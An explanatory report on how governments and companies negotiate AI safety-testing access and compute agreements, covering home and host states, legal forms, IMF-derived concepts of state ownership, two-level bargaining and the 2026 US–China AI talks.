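# International agreements on AI safety testing and compute access: small-group negotiation and host-state ownership

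## The parties, and what they bargain over

International agreements on AI safety testing and compute access settle who may examine the most capable AI models before their release, who may buy or rent the hardware that runs them, and on what conditions. A handful of governments and companies write most of the terms. Other states then have to carry some of them out, for instance by licensing a data centre or by checking where a shipment of chips ends up. Whether they do so may depend on ownership, which here means a state's own commitment to an agreement. (Legal property in a company, in chips or in a building is asset ownership, a separate matter.)

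### Developers, compute and testers

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current capability. The group is small, and Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* listed five major ones in the United States in May 2026: Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic.

Training a model and running it for customers takes compute, meaning specialised chips and the data centres and power that run them. Analysts usually measure compute in H100-equivalents, dividing a chip's peak operations per second by those of the H100, made by the American company Nvidia. The unit ignores memory and software, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* points out, but no better unit is in general use. Most frontier developers do not own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the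 industry, so a bargain over compute tends to involve a cloud company as well as the developer and the chip seller.

Pre-release testing examines a model for dangerous capabilities or weak safeguards before the developer offers it to the public. At that stage the model runs only on machines the developer controls, so an outside tester needs the developer to provide access, and often a version of the model that the public will never get. Developers frequently supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a US government announcement of May 2026. Testers can use these versions to measure what the model is able to do, because with the safeguards on they learn mostly what it refuses to do.

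The AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is one of the two government testers that matter most. Britain founded it in 2023 and renamed it from "AI Safety Institute" in February 2025 (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*). It studies risks such as AI models helping with chemical weapons and cyber-attacks, and receives models before release under voluntary agreements. *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV Profit in October 2026, calls it the best-funded government agency doing this work regularly.

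The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), housed in NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. It too began in 2023 as an AI Safety Institute. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations. Congress had not given it permanent legal standing as of that month, Tom's Hardware reported.

Both bodies work by consent, which may have to come from a government as well as the developer. According to Politico's sources, cited in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, the White House asked the two companies in September 2026 to keep new models from the British institute until US authorities had tested them. Britain announced in October that it would have access again. Its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was confident of testing the latest models but told reporters that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed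 about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

### Home states and host states

The home state is the state whose law governs the developer as a company. For OpenAI and Anthropic, it is the United States. A host state has a foreign developer, data centre or testing arrangement operating on its territory, and its authorities must act for the agreement's terms to be carried out. A country whose citizens merely use a foreign chatbot is not a host, because no agreement depends on action by its officials.

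A state that hosts a data centre has the most leverage, because it controls the land, the grid connection, the permits and the customs post through which the chips arrive. The legal basis for this control is the territorial principle, under which a state may exercise jurisdiction over conduct that occurs on its territory or has substantial effects there (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025, *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*).

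A developer's office gives the host state less leverage. The host can apply its employment, tax and company law to the local firm and its staff, but the model's files and the decisions about its release may be in another country. Google DeepMind is an awkward case because it has its headquarters in London and an American parent. The Indian Express' statement that Britain is not home to any major AI developer makes sense only if a developer's nationality is that of its parent. The parent's nationality probably does determine who has the final power to order or forbid a release.

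Hosting a testing body gives a state control over the body's budget, staff and secrecy rules, but not over the models it tests. Britain is in this position with American models. When CAISI tests an American model, there is no separate host state, because the model's home state is doing the testing.

The definitions fit less well when the parts of a service lie in different countries. Suppose an American developer's model runs on chips in a Gulf state for a customer in a third country. The United States is the home state and the Gulf state is the host. The third country is neither, although its citizens may depend on the service. It can regulate the customer, for example by forbidding a hospital to send patient records abroad, and it can try to block the service at its border, but it has no control over the chips or the model.

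The US government can give the developer orders wherever the chips are. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the country, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had to disable both models for all its customers to be sure of complying, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). In the Gulf case, the data centre would keep running under such an order, but the customer would lose access to the models. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic had restored global access to Fable 5 by 1 July.

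The United States can also give orders to an operator in the Gulf, the firm that runs the data centre or sells its cloud service, if that firm is American. Under the nationality principle, a state may claim jurisdiction over its own companies even for what they do abroad, and both the United States and China have passed laws that compel their firms to hand over data wherever they store it. If the operator is a Gulf company, Washington can act only through the developer and through export licences, which are required to send controlled chips abroad.

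The Gulf state can order the operator, whatever its nationality, to open the building to inspectors or shut it down, provided the state's domestic law gives its regulators those powers. American inspectors cannot enter without the state's consent. But the state cannot make the developer keep serving the model or send the next one. Richardson and colleagues stress that claiming jurisdiction does not by itself give a state control, which depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing international agreements. Each government lacks powers that only the other has, which gives them a reason to negotiate.

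As of April 2026, US export controls generally permitted Chinese customers to use cloud compute outside China, including in third countries, subject to limits on the end use and to sanctions screening, according to Epoch AI. Rules about where chips may travel do little to control who logs in to them. The operator is best placed to know who the users are, so Richardson and colleagues take up an earlier proposal that operators act as record-keepers and enforcers for governments.

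### Where the compute and the developers are

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* (October 2026) gives the most recent estimate of where the hardware has gone. Using customs records and domestic production figures, it reports that 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. According to an investor newsletter, Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, the data run to June 2026 and show the American share rising from 60–63% a year in 2022–2024 to 78% in the first half of 2026. These details are second-hand and worth checking against Epoch's own data.

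An older method, which uses public records to count clusters (large groups of chips working together), gives nearly the same answer for the United States. According to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the country had almost three-quarters of the world's advanced clusters in May 2025. The two methods have different weaknesses, so their close agreement is some reassurance about the American figure.

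China's share is much less certain. The Federal Reserve (2026), which used cluster data up to July 2025, treats the Chinese numbers as lower bounds because so much of the country's infrastructure is hidden. Customs records also miss smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, so if China held a tenth, it would have 1.7 million. ChinaTalk's estimate is about 2.8 million, partly because it includes chips that Chinese users reach remotely in other countries, and it claims accuracy only to within an order of magnitude.

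The number of data centres in a country is a poor measure of its AI compute. The *AI Index* lists 5,427 in the United States, and La Nación's *Estados Unidos concentra la mayor cantidad de centros de datos* cites the index for 529 in Germany, 523 in Britain and 449 in China. Germany ranks above China on this count, though China is generally thought to have more AI compute. One data centre can have many times the capacity of another. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world.

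The location of AI compute is also distinct from who owns it and who uses it. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The estimate is based on chip purchases and misses some buyers. Many clusters serve customers remotely, so, as *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) cautions, a cluster's location does not show who uses it.

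Much of the data-centre investment in host states is in projects operated by American companies. Richardson and colleagues studied 775 existing and planned data-centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States, using data up to the third quarter of 2024. American companies operated 18% of the projects by number but 48% by investment value, which the study uses as a stand-in for compute. Among projects reported to have AI uses, the American share by value was 56%. Companies from the host country operated 11% of total value and Chinese companies 5%, though the Chinese figure is probably an underestimate. All these shares are rough because more than a third of the value was in projects whose operator the researchers could not identify.

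According to Epoch AI's figures, about 18% of compute lies outside the United States and China. If American firms operate half of that, Washington can claim jurisdiction, by territory or by the operator's nationality, over roughly four-fifths of the compute supplied since 2022. This estimate is crude because it combines chip counts with investment values, and 2026 data with 2024 data, but no plausible correction would give any host state a comparable position.

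Developers are concentrated in even fewer countries. According to *AI Index* figures reported by The Next Web (2026), American organisations produced 50 "notable" models in 2025 and Chinese organisations produced 30, up from 15 the year before. South Korea came third with five. "Notable" is a broader category than "frontier", so these counts probably overstate how many countries have a frontier developer. For most countries, the home state of any model worth testing before release is the United States or China.

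Other states still have things to trade. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, and South Korean firms supply key memory. The Carnegie Endowment observes that grid capacity, permits and local opposition are constraining American data-centre construction, while Gulf states offer energy and capital to attract developers. In a typical bargain on compute, a state therefore offers power, money and sites in exchange for chips, with conditions on their use. In a bargain on testing, a government offers expertise and an independent check in exchange for access to a developer's models.

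### The legal forms

Governments and companies write these bargains down in several forms, which differ in whom they bind and in how easily someone can end them.

| Form | Whom it binds | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | The states that consent to it, under international law | A party that withdraws on the treaty's terms, or all parties together |
| Joint declaration | Normally no one in law; the signatories put their reputation behind it | Any signatory, by ceasing to follow it |
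| Memorandum of understanding | Normally no one in law; it records what the signatories intend | Either side, usually by notice or by simply stopping |
| Export licence | The exporter, and the buyer through conditions attached to the sale | The government that issues it |
| Contract | The companies or agencies that sign it | The signatories on its terms, or a court; a government can also forbid its performance |

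The host state's role varies widely from row to row. It is a party to a treaty, which it can refuse to join, but not to an export licence. A US licence for chips bound for a Gulf data centre, for example, is between the US government and the exporter, yet its conditions may have little effect unless the host state's own officials monitor the site and the border.

The United States can also impose a licence requirement suddenly. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely legal basis for the June 2026 order. Under the act, the Commerce Department may privately "inform" a company that it needs a licence for a given activity. The department had often sent such letters about chip exports to China, but applying one to all foreign nationals everywhere was new. It does not publish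 these letters, and it did not publish this one, so the legal basis remains an inference. Voluntary terms can be secret too. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 and had still not released it in September. This secrecy makes it hard for foreign governments to prepare to act on the terms.

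Most testing rests on voluntary agreements, which, like memoranda, are not binding. UK AISI did not see Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 before its release in September 2026, despite having what its director called long-standing arrangements with developers. British law would not have helped, and the plans ministers announced in October contained "no new regulatory power" and "no obligation on AI developers", according to Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body (quoted in ITPro, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*).

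Contracts bind their parties more firmly, but a customer's contract with Anthropic could not keep Fable 5 running against a US government order. The law firm Greenberg Traurig concluded in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that developers and their customers should consider whether they need internal controls based on users' nationality. In a paper announced by the University of Surrey, Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski argue that Britain should run frontier models on local machines as protection against a "foreign kill switch" and negotiate guarantees of access with other governments. The form of such a guarantee would matter as much as its wording, because a memorandum would place no new legal limits on the US government, and a treaty would do so only if the United States agreed to it.

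## What it means for a state to own an agreement

A government can sign a memorandum or a treaty and then do almost nothing to carry it out. Development lenders faced this problem decades before anyone negotiated over AI chips, and the idea that a state can "own" an agreement comes from their attempts to explain it.

### From lending to peacebuilding

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to governments that are short of money to pay for imports and foreign debts. It attaches policy conditions to the loans, such as a cut in the budget deficit, and can stop paying out if the borrower does not meet them. Making a benefit depend on the recipient carrying out stated measures is called conditionality. Weiss (2002), in *New IMF Conditionality Guidelines*, called it an inherent feature of all IMF lending. By the IMF's own account, some conditions go back to the mid-1950s, but their scope widened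 a good deal from the early 1980s. The aim of covering every policy that mattered to a programme then conflicted with the aim of staying out of national decisions.

In September 2002 the IMF revised its guidelines on conditionality for the first time since 1979. One stated purpose was to promote national ownership of reforms (IMF 2002). The *Guidelines on Conditionality* do not define ownership, but several of the rules show what the drafters meant by it. The borrower has primary responsibility for choosing, designing and carrying out its policies. Its authorities prepare the letter that sets out those policies, with help from IMF staff. The IMF approves a loan only if it is satisfied that the borrower is "sufficiently committed" to the programme.

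Definitions of ownership come from the work of IMF staff around the same time. Konstantinidis and Reinsberg (2019), in *IMF Conditionality and Ownership*, quote an IMF text of 2001 that defined it as "a willing assumption of responsibility". Boughton and Mourmouras (2002), in *Is Policy Ownership An Operational Concept?*, used the word in much the same way. They observed that loan conditions are usually a compromise between what the IMF and the government each wanted at the start. If the government is satisfied enough with the compromise to take responsibility for it, it owns terms that it would not have chosen alone. If it accepts the terms only to get the money, its weak commitment might lead to poor implementation. Boughton (2003), in *Who's in Charge?*, added that the commitment has to be genuine and broadly held, so a finance minister's commitment alone is not enough.

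The economist Allan Drazen (2002), in *Conditionality and Ownership in IMF Lending*, offered a stricter definition. Ownership is roughly the extent to which a country is interested in pursuing reforms independently of any incentives the lenders provide. Suppose a government at first opposes inspections of its data centres, changes its mind during the negotiations, partly because it is offered chips, and ends up thinking the inspections are worth having. By Boughton and Mourmouras's definition, it may well own the agreement. By Drazen's, that depends on whether it would still want the inspections without the offer of chips. His test is harder to apply, since outsiders seldom see what a government would do without the incentive. The weakness of the other definition is that any government that wants the money can profess a willing assumption of responsibility.

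The Paris Declaration (OECD, 2005) shifted the emphasis from attitudes to leadership. Ministers from developed and developing countries and the heads of aid institutions agreed to it in March 2005. In the section on ownership, recipient governments committed to lead their own development strategies "through broad consultative processes", turn them into programmes and annual budgets, and coordinate the aid they received. Donors committed to respect that leadership and, whenever possible, to base their conditions on the recipient's own strategy. The signatories also agreed on 12 indicators of progress. Outsiders can check budgets and consultations but not attitudes. However, a government can write its strategy to suit donors, so the documents may show leadership even when the government has little conviction.

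In peacebuilding after wars, where foreign missions sometimes governed territory directly, people disagreed about whether "local ownership" meant writing the plan or only accepting it. Donais (2009), in *Empowerment or Imposition?*, distinguished liberal from communitarian peacebuilding, which make very different assumptions about the role of local actors. Roughly, liberal peacebuilders arrive with a model of elections and markets and hope that local people will adopt it as their own, while communitarians want institutions to grow out of the society's own traditions. In a later book, Donais gives elite ownership and civil society separate chapters, and asks in the chapter on Bosnia whether imposition can produce ownership.

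Most agreements on chips resemble the liberal version. A few governments arrive with terms and hope that the others will take them up.

### Four components

Ownership here means how far those who must carry out an agreement at home helped to write it, want its results and accept responsibility for it. In practice, some of these can be present without the others, as may happen in a host state that has promised to inspect a data centre every three months and report whether all the imported chips are still there.

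| Component | The question for this state | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Authorship | Did its officials draft the inspection terms, or change them? | Earlier drafts, amendments, its own prior proposals |
| Commitment | Would it want the inspections if nobody rewarded them? | Inspections it already carries out, or money spent before any reward |
| Authority and capacity to act | Can a regulator lawfully enter, and does it have inspectors who know one chip from another? | Statutes, budgets, trained staff |
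| Public acceptance | Will parliament, local firms and voters put up with it? | Votes, consultations, survival through a change of government |

Authorship is probably the least essential of the four. If Boughton and Mourmouras are right, a state can come to own terms that others drafted. Most countries that apply an international technical standard did not help write it. Authorship still makes commitment more likely, partly because officials who took part in the drafting had a chance to remove terms they could not accept. But it can also be a formality. A letter of intent to the IMF comes from the borrower's authorities, but they draft it knowing what the IMF requires.

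Authority and capacity fit less easily in the list. The IMF's guidelines name ownership and administrative capacity as separate requirements, with good reason, because they call for different remedies. A willing government without inspectors needs money and training, which would do little for a government that has inspectors but would prefer not to send them. Authority and capacity still belong in the list because the people whose ownership matters are those who must act, and a ministry's enthusiasm is of little use if it has no legal power to enter the sites it needs to inspect.

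This broad definition can make the argument circular. If ownership includes everything that implementation requires, then "states implement what they own" is true by definition and explains nothing. Donors could explain any failed programme by saying that the country had not really owned it. A meaningful test of the claim needs evidence of commitment that predates implementation and is separate from it. The last column of the table lists such evidence.

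### Consent, sovereignty and property

Consent is the act of agreeing, usually by signature, and it can be valid even if the state does not want to carry out the terms. The government Boughton and Mourmouras describe, which accepts conditions only to get the finance, has consented. The law of treaties requires little more than this, which is one reason the legal form of an agreement is a poor guide to whether states will carry it out.

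Sovereignty is the right to decide, so a state remains sovereign whether it refuses an agreement or accepts one it dislikes. Outsiders can encourage ownership while withholding sovereignty. Bargués-Pedreny, in *Conceptualising Local Ownership as ‘Reflexive Cooperation’*, finds this paradox in peacebuilding policy: since the late 1990s, international bodies have grown more willing to transfer ownership to local people while explicitly assuming that self-government should be avoided. Ownership in this sense comes close to responsibility without power. A host state that must enforce chip rules it can neither amend nor reject might reasonably complain that its ownership is of this kind.

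A state can easily have asset ownership without owning the terms. Suppose a Gulf government's investment fund owns a data centre outright, including the chips, and a US export licence restricts who may use the machines. The government has authority over the site and can probably inspect it, but it did not write the licence and may see little point in some of the restrictions. Owning the data centre gives it a reason to comply, because it wants future shipments, but also a reason to rent the machines to as many customers as possible, including some the licence excludes. So we can infer from asset ownership what the state stands to gain or lose, but nothing definite about its commitment.

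Ownership is harder to judge when the ruler wants the agreement but the ministry and the public do not. Drazen distinguishes government ownership, meaning that the authorities want the programme, from country ownership, which also includes the other groups able to block it. He quotes Khan and Sharma, who asked whether "ownership" refers to the ministers who negotiate, the bureaucracy that has to approve the legislation, or civil society at large. The answer depends on whose acts the agreement requires. If it requires only one licence, the ruler's signature may be enough. Quarterly inspections over ten years depend on junior officials, the annual budget and perhaps the ruler's successor, so the ministry's support matters more than it would for a single licence, and the ruler's matters less. One should assess each group's support separately rather than average them into a single score for the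 country.

Finally, a government may have written the terms and strongly want them met, but be unable to compel the company. Britain was close to this position when UK AISI did not test Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 before its release. Britain had authorship, commitment and technical capacity, but lacked authority. The IMF's rule is to set conditions only on matters "reasonably within the member's direct or indirect control". By that standard, a clause requiring a host state to ensure that foreign developers submit their models before release would be badly drafted, unless the state had some indirect hold on them, such as a power to keep untested models off its market. Failure to meet such a clause would be weak evidence about ownership, because the state might have done everything it could.

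### If a government wants the measures, why attach conditions?

Drazen thought that the IMF struggled in its documents with an obvious question and often avoided it. Why does a lender need to attach conditions to a programme if it is in the country's own interest and the government knows this? Conditions look unnecessary if the government fully owns the programme, and futile if it has no ownership, since an unwilling government will find ways round them. Yet the IMF held that ownership and conditionality were both essential.

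The IMF answered that money and reform form a single package. A country with a balance-of-payments problem has to change its policies anyway, the loan lets it do so more gradually, and conditions assure each side that the other will do its part. Khan and Sharma (2001), in *IMF Conditionality and Country Ownership of Programs*, defended conditions with finance theory and, as Drazen reports, by analogy with private banks. A bank asks for reports and collateral because the borrower might otherwise use the money in ways that endanger repayment. The IMF can take no collateral from a state, so it uses conditions instead. These also benefit borrowers by making loans easier to get. A chip exporter is in a similar position because it cannot easily take chips back from another country.

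Others explain loan conditions as a response to changes of mind or to doubts about motives. A government may sincerely want to invest a loan but prefer to spend it once it has the money, which economists call time inconsistency. Conditions help by tying the government to its earlier plan. A host state could likewise find inspections more acceptable before the chips arrive than after its firms have paying customers for those chips. Lenders also often cannot tell a serious government from one that is pretending, so a serious government may signal its intentions by accepting conditions that a pretender would find too burdensome.

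Drazen gave less credit to the idea that the two sides share goals and differ only about means or timing. He granted that such cases exist, but said the claim had the flavour of "window-dressing". A government that does not know how to carry out the programme needs technical assistance, which conditions will not supply. He thought conditions make sense only where interests conflict, whether between lender and borrower, between the borrower and other lenders, or within the country. Conflict within the country interested him most, because it allows a government to want both the programme and the conditions.

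He modelled this with an interest group that can veto reform. The group's welfare is αV + (1 − α)W, where V is its private benefit from existing policy, W is national output minus the cost of repaying the loan, and α, between 0 and 1, is the weight it gives to its private benefit. A low α therefore means high ownership. If the loan comes without conditions, the group can block reform and still get the money, so it allows reform only if it prefers reform to keeping the old policy with the loan. If the loan depends on reform, blocking reform also loses the money, so more groups accept it. Conditions therefore change the outcome only when α lies between two thresholds. Below the lower one, the group supports reform even without conditions, and above the higher one, it blocks reform whatever the lender does.

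The effect of loan conditions depends largely on the bargaining inside the country. Drazen found that conditions add nothing if the government can already make take-it-or-leave-it proposals and the loan does nothing for the interest group. If the group makes the proposals, conditions can help the government hold out, since the group knows that the money arrives only with the reform. A technology ministry that wants chip inspections could use an American condition in this way against a trade ministry that does not, but the argument applies only if some ministry already wants the inspections.

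In all these replies the conditions work on people who are partly willing, but the conditions may themselves reduce willingness. Konstantinidis and Reinsberg call this crowding out. The detail, pace and order of the required reforms convey information to the borrowing government, and in their model conditionality undermines ownership as a result. Boughton was more hopeful, arguing that the potential conflict shrinks when a programme's design takes the country's interests and circumstances into account. Both views can be right if lenders design some programmes well and others badly, and statistical studies of IMF lending could show how often each happens.

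### A state that signs and shelves

A rational government can sign an agreement that it does not intend to carry out, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Signing is worth 8 to the state, perhaps in access to chips. Implementation, meaning the inspections and the law and staff behind them, reduces its payoff by 10. If the state signs and does not implement, the other parties punish it with probability 0.5. Punishment would reduce its payoff by 12, so its expected loss is 6. The state values the result of the inspections for its own sake at v, which measures its commitment.

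| Choice | Payoff | If v = 1 | If v = 3 | If v = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay out | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sign, do not implement | 8 − 6 = 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Sign and implement | 8 − 10 + v = v − 2 | −1 | 1 | 3 |

The state implements the agreement only if v − 2 is at least 2, so v must be at least 4. With v = 1, it signs the agreement but does not implement it. Its consent is genuine, since signing leaves it better off than staying out, but it was never going to inspect anything.

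The reward of 8 does not affect the choice between implementing and shelving, because the state collects it either way. Doubling it would attract more signatures but would not increase inspections. Harsher punishment is also of limited use. If the probability rises to 0.75, the expected loss is 9, and the state with v = 1 gets −1 whether it shelves or implements. It would do better to stay out, so the agreement would lose a signatory without gaining any inspections.

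Withholding the reward until the inspections have taken place does more. Shelving then yields −6, and any state with v of at least 2 will sign and implement, including the state with v = 3 that would otherwise shelve the agreement. If the reward were given in advance and there were no punishment, v would have to be at least 10. The result resembles Drazen's. States with v above 10 need no conditions, states between 2 and 10 may need them and will respond if they are well designed, and no condition will move a state below 2 with a reward of this size. A reward of more than 9, given only on proof of inspection, would bring in even the state with v = 1, so outside rewards can in principle substitute for commitment. This requires that the other parties can see whether the inspections happened and still have something to withhold. The IMF keeps something to withhold by paying in instalments, and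 an exporter could do the same by releasing chips in batches.

If conditions crowd out ownership, stricter terms can lower v. A state with v = 5 implements the agreement under the original terms. If the other parties raise the probability of punishment to 0.6, and the government resents the stricter terms enough for v to fall to 2.5, shelving yields 0.8 and implementing yields 0.5, so the state shelves the agreement instead. Whether real governments react this strongly is an empirical question. The calculation also assumes that the state acts as one person. A ruler with v = 5 may depend on a ministry with v = 1, and if the regulator has no legal power to enter the building, no inspection can take place, whatever the value of v.

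### The argument, premise by premise

The case for worrying about weak ownership in agreements on testing and compute can now be put in three premises.

1. Implementation needs acts that only the host state can perform.
2. Outside rewards and penalties do not reliably replace domestic commitment.
3. Terms written by a few states tend to lack that commitment elsewhere.

So terms written by a few tend not to be carried out in the states that did not write them.

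The conclusion is somewhat stronger than the premises allow. Unreliable outside pressure may still work more often than not, and some terms are so easy to carry out that a state will do so with hardly any commitment. In the example above, the threat of punishment would be enough by itself if the implementation cost were below 6. The premises support only the claim that host states will carry out terms that depend on outside pressure less often than similar terms they wanted and helped to write.

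The first premise would fail if exporters and developers could enforce the terms from a distance. They can already enforce some terms this way. Anthropic, for example, did not need a host state's help to cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. The premise is much more plausible for entering buildings, checking customs declarations and prosecuting smugglers. Chips that reliably reported their location would weaken it even for these tasks, provided that nobody on site could tamper with them.

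The second premise would be weakened if a set of states that showed little commitment beforehand implemented their agreements about as fully as committed states did, because the rewards were large and someone checked. They would also have to keep implementing the agreements after receiving the rewards. A single success would not be enough, since the premise is about reliability. Counting signatures would not be enough either, because states that shelve an agreement also sign it.

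The third premise is the most open to doubt, because a state can own an agreement it did not help write. The premise would be false if states outside the drafting group regularly spent money and passed laws to carry out the terms without being paid or threatened, as a government might if it feared AI-assisted cyber-attacks as much as the drafters did. It would also be false if the states that wrote the terms were no more committed to them than the rest. Weak commitment would then be a problem, but the small number of drafters would not be its cause, and including more states in the negotiations would not fix it.

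## How governments and companies reach terms

How firmly a state commits to an agreement depends partly on how its government came to accept it. Governments bargain with foreign parties and with their own legislatures, ministries and companies at the same time, and terms that satisfy one may be unacceptable to another.

### Negotiating abroad and at home

In *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), the political scientist Robert Putnam described international negotiation as a two-level game. At the first level, negotiators seek a tentative agreement with each other. At the second, each seeks approval from the people at home who could block it. Putnam called this ratification, whether it requires a formal vote or only the cooperation of a ministry or an industry.

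A side's "win-set" is the range of agreements that would get approval at home. Suppose two states are negotiating how soon each must tell the other about a serious AI incident. State A wants fast warnings, and its legislature would accept any deadline up to 72 hours. State B wants time to investigate first, and its security ministry would accept nothing shorter than 24 hours. They could agree on any deadline from 24 to 72 hours, and if they split the difference they will settle on 48.

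Now suppose A's legislature will accept no more than 36 hours. The possible deadlines run from 24 to 36 hours, and the midpoint is 30, which is closer to what A wanted. A's negotiator gains from having less room, because she can truthfully say that her legislature would reject anything longer than 36 hours. But if the legislature insists on 12 hours, no deadline suits both sides. Since B cannot easily check what A's legislature would accept, A's negotiator also has a reason to exaggerate how strict it is, and may lose a deal that both sides could have ratified.

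Putnam thought the size of a win-set depends on preferences and coalitions at home, the rules for ratification, and what the negotiators do to win support. The US Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty, which leaves a president with a small win-set. An understanding between two presidents is easier to reach because it needs no vote, but a successor can easily drop it.

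He also distinguished two ways of breaking an agreement. In voluntary defection, a government could comply but prefers not to, like the state in the earlier calculation that signs the agreement and then shelves it. In involuntary defection, the government wants to comply but cannot get the approval it needs, for instance because parliament refuses to let inspectors into data centres. Threatening the government does little good in the second case unless the threat also sways parliament.

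Putnam's main example was the Bonn summit of 1978, where the United States promised to let domestic oil prices rise to world levels and West Germany promised to stimulate its economy. In each country, some officials already wanted the promised policy but probably could not have enacted it without the deal. In Drazen's model of IMF lending, outside terms similarly help one domestic group against another. Putnam allowed that foreign pressure might also change people's minds, though it could provoke a backlash.

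### Companies as negotiators

Companies appear in Putnam's account mostly as domestic groups that a government has to satisfy. John Stopford and Susan Strange gave them a larger part in *Rival States, Rival Firms* (1991), a study of multinational companies in Brazil, Malaysia and Kenya. They argued that diplomacy had become triangular, meaning that governments bargained with companies as well as with each other, and companies bargained among themselves. Governments were competing for industries that would create wealth at home, and companies controlled much of the technology, capital and access to foreign markets that those industries needed.

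All three kinds of bargaining occur in AI. The United States and China negotiate over AI incidents, Britain negotiates with Anthropic over access to its models, and developers negotiate with cloud companies over chips. One bargain can also undo or depend on another. The June 2026 US order to suspend Fable 5 overrode whatever Anthropic had promised its customers. A promise between two governments to report AI incidents achieves little unless developers tell their own governments about them.

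Stopford and Strange's triangle shows who bargains with whom, but it does not by itself predict who will get the better terms or for how long.

### Who is stronger after the data centre is built?

Raymond Vernon, an economist who studied multinational companies, predicted in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971) that foreign investors lose bargaining power once they have built. Before building, an investor can take its money elsewhere. Afterward, the host state can demand better terms because the investor cannot move the mine or oil field. Vernon's idea is known as the obsolescing bargain because the original bargain becomes obsolete.

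In an invented example, an American company plans to spend $10 billion on a data centre in one country, with $3 billion going to the building and power supply and $7 billion to chips. Over five years it expects to earn $13 billion after running costs, a profit of $3 billion. Another country offers a site where the company would make a profit of $2 billion. The first country can therefore take at most $1 billion in taxes and fees before the company chooses the other site.

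Once the data centre is running, the company has already spent the $10 billion. If it left, it might recover $4 billion by moving or selling the chips, so it would do better to stay as long as the host took less than $9 billion of the expected $13 billion. The host can now ask for up to nine times as much as before, if no court or foreign government intervenes.

The example leaves out how fast chips age. Suppose that after four years the company has to decide whether to spend another $7 billion on new ones. It can again choose where to invest, as it could before it built the data centre, and if the host has taken most of its earnings, it will put the new chips somewhere else. The host's power is probably greatest soon after a shipment and falls as the next one approaches. The host of a copper mine has decades before the company faces such a decision, but the host of a data centre may have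 only a few years. Stephen Kobrin's *Testing the Bargaining Hypothesis in the Manufacturing Sector in Developing Countries* (1987) similarly found that the bargain did not generally become obsolete in manufacturing, where companies could keep their bargaining position by bringing in new technology.

The supplier and its home state can also withhold model access and new chips after the data centre is built. Model access can end within a day, as it did with Fable 5. Cutting off chips works more slowly because those already installed keep running, but without new shipments the data centre will fall behind, and it may have trouble with repairs and software. A host that seized the data centre would therefore get only the machines already there.

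The opposite of what Vernon predicted can happen if the host's own investment fund buys the chips. The host has then spent money it cannot easily recover, which weakens its position in the next negotiation and lets the foreign supplier and the government that licenses the exports ask for more.

China seems to have worried about a similar dependence. Lizzi Lee reported in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* that Beijing had deliberately slowed its purchases of Nvidia's H200 chip, which Washington was willing to license, while it debated internally whether buying the chips would deepen its reliance on American technology. In November 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, still saw a "paucity of orders", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He attributed this to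 China's wish to build its own chips. Most host states have no chip industry of their own, so they would lose much more by refusing to buy.

A host keeps its power over land, permits and electricity. Grid connections are scarce, so a company cannot quickly replace a good one. The obsolescing bargain therefore probably holds for the building and its power supply, and for a few years at a time for the chips, but not for access to models. A host would do better to seek improved terms when the company needs to expand than to wait until it is deciding whether to replace its chips.

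### The US–China talks of 2026

No AI negotiation in 2026 had more powerful parties than the one between the United States and China. Neither can easily force terms on the other, and both governments say publicly what they think they gained, so the case shows how much two sides can agree to when both write the terms.

The American and Chinese governments held an AI dialogue in May 2024 and agreed later that year that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons. They had not formally discussed AI risks since, according to the newsletter aisafetychina, in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Anthropic's Mythos gave both governments a reason to resume talks in the spring of 2026. The company kept the model from general release for fear that hackers would exploit it. Lee said Beijing was sceptical at first, then grew concerned that American companies might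 develop powerful cyber tools and deny them to China, leaving Chinese networks exposed.

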